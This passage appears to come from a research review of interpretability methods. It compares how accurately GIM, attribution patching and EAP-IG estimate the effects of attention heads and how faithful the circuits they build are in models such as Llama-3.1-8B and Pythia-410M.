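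Edin and colleagues report leading results on circuits for GIM, but Zhang and Wang found that it had larger errors than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Scale could explain some of the disagreement, since halving every score gives large errors but leaves the order, and therefore the circuit, unchanged. However, GIM also changed the order. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the five heads with the largest exact effects, compared with 46% for attribution patching. By design, GIM raises the scores of attention inputs that can replace one another, and these have small effects when patched alone. That would fit these results, but nobody appears to have tested whether such inputs account for them.

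The size of the disadvantage also depends on the measure. Over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching (2.6% against 4.4%), but it did worse on the five most important heads.

The hypernym task of Hanna and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because they also used activation patching to build circuits from exact effects, which have no estimation error. With 2,000 connections, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while the circuits from activation patching were not fully faithful. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done better because it left out heads that work against the right answer. If so, its circuit would match the model's performance while leaving out part of what the model does.
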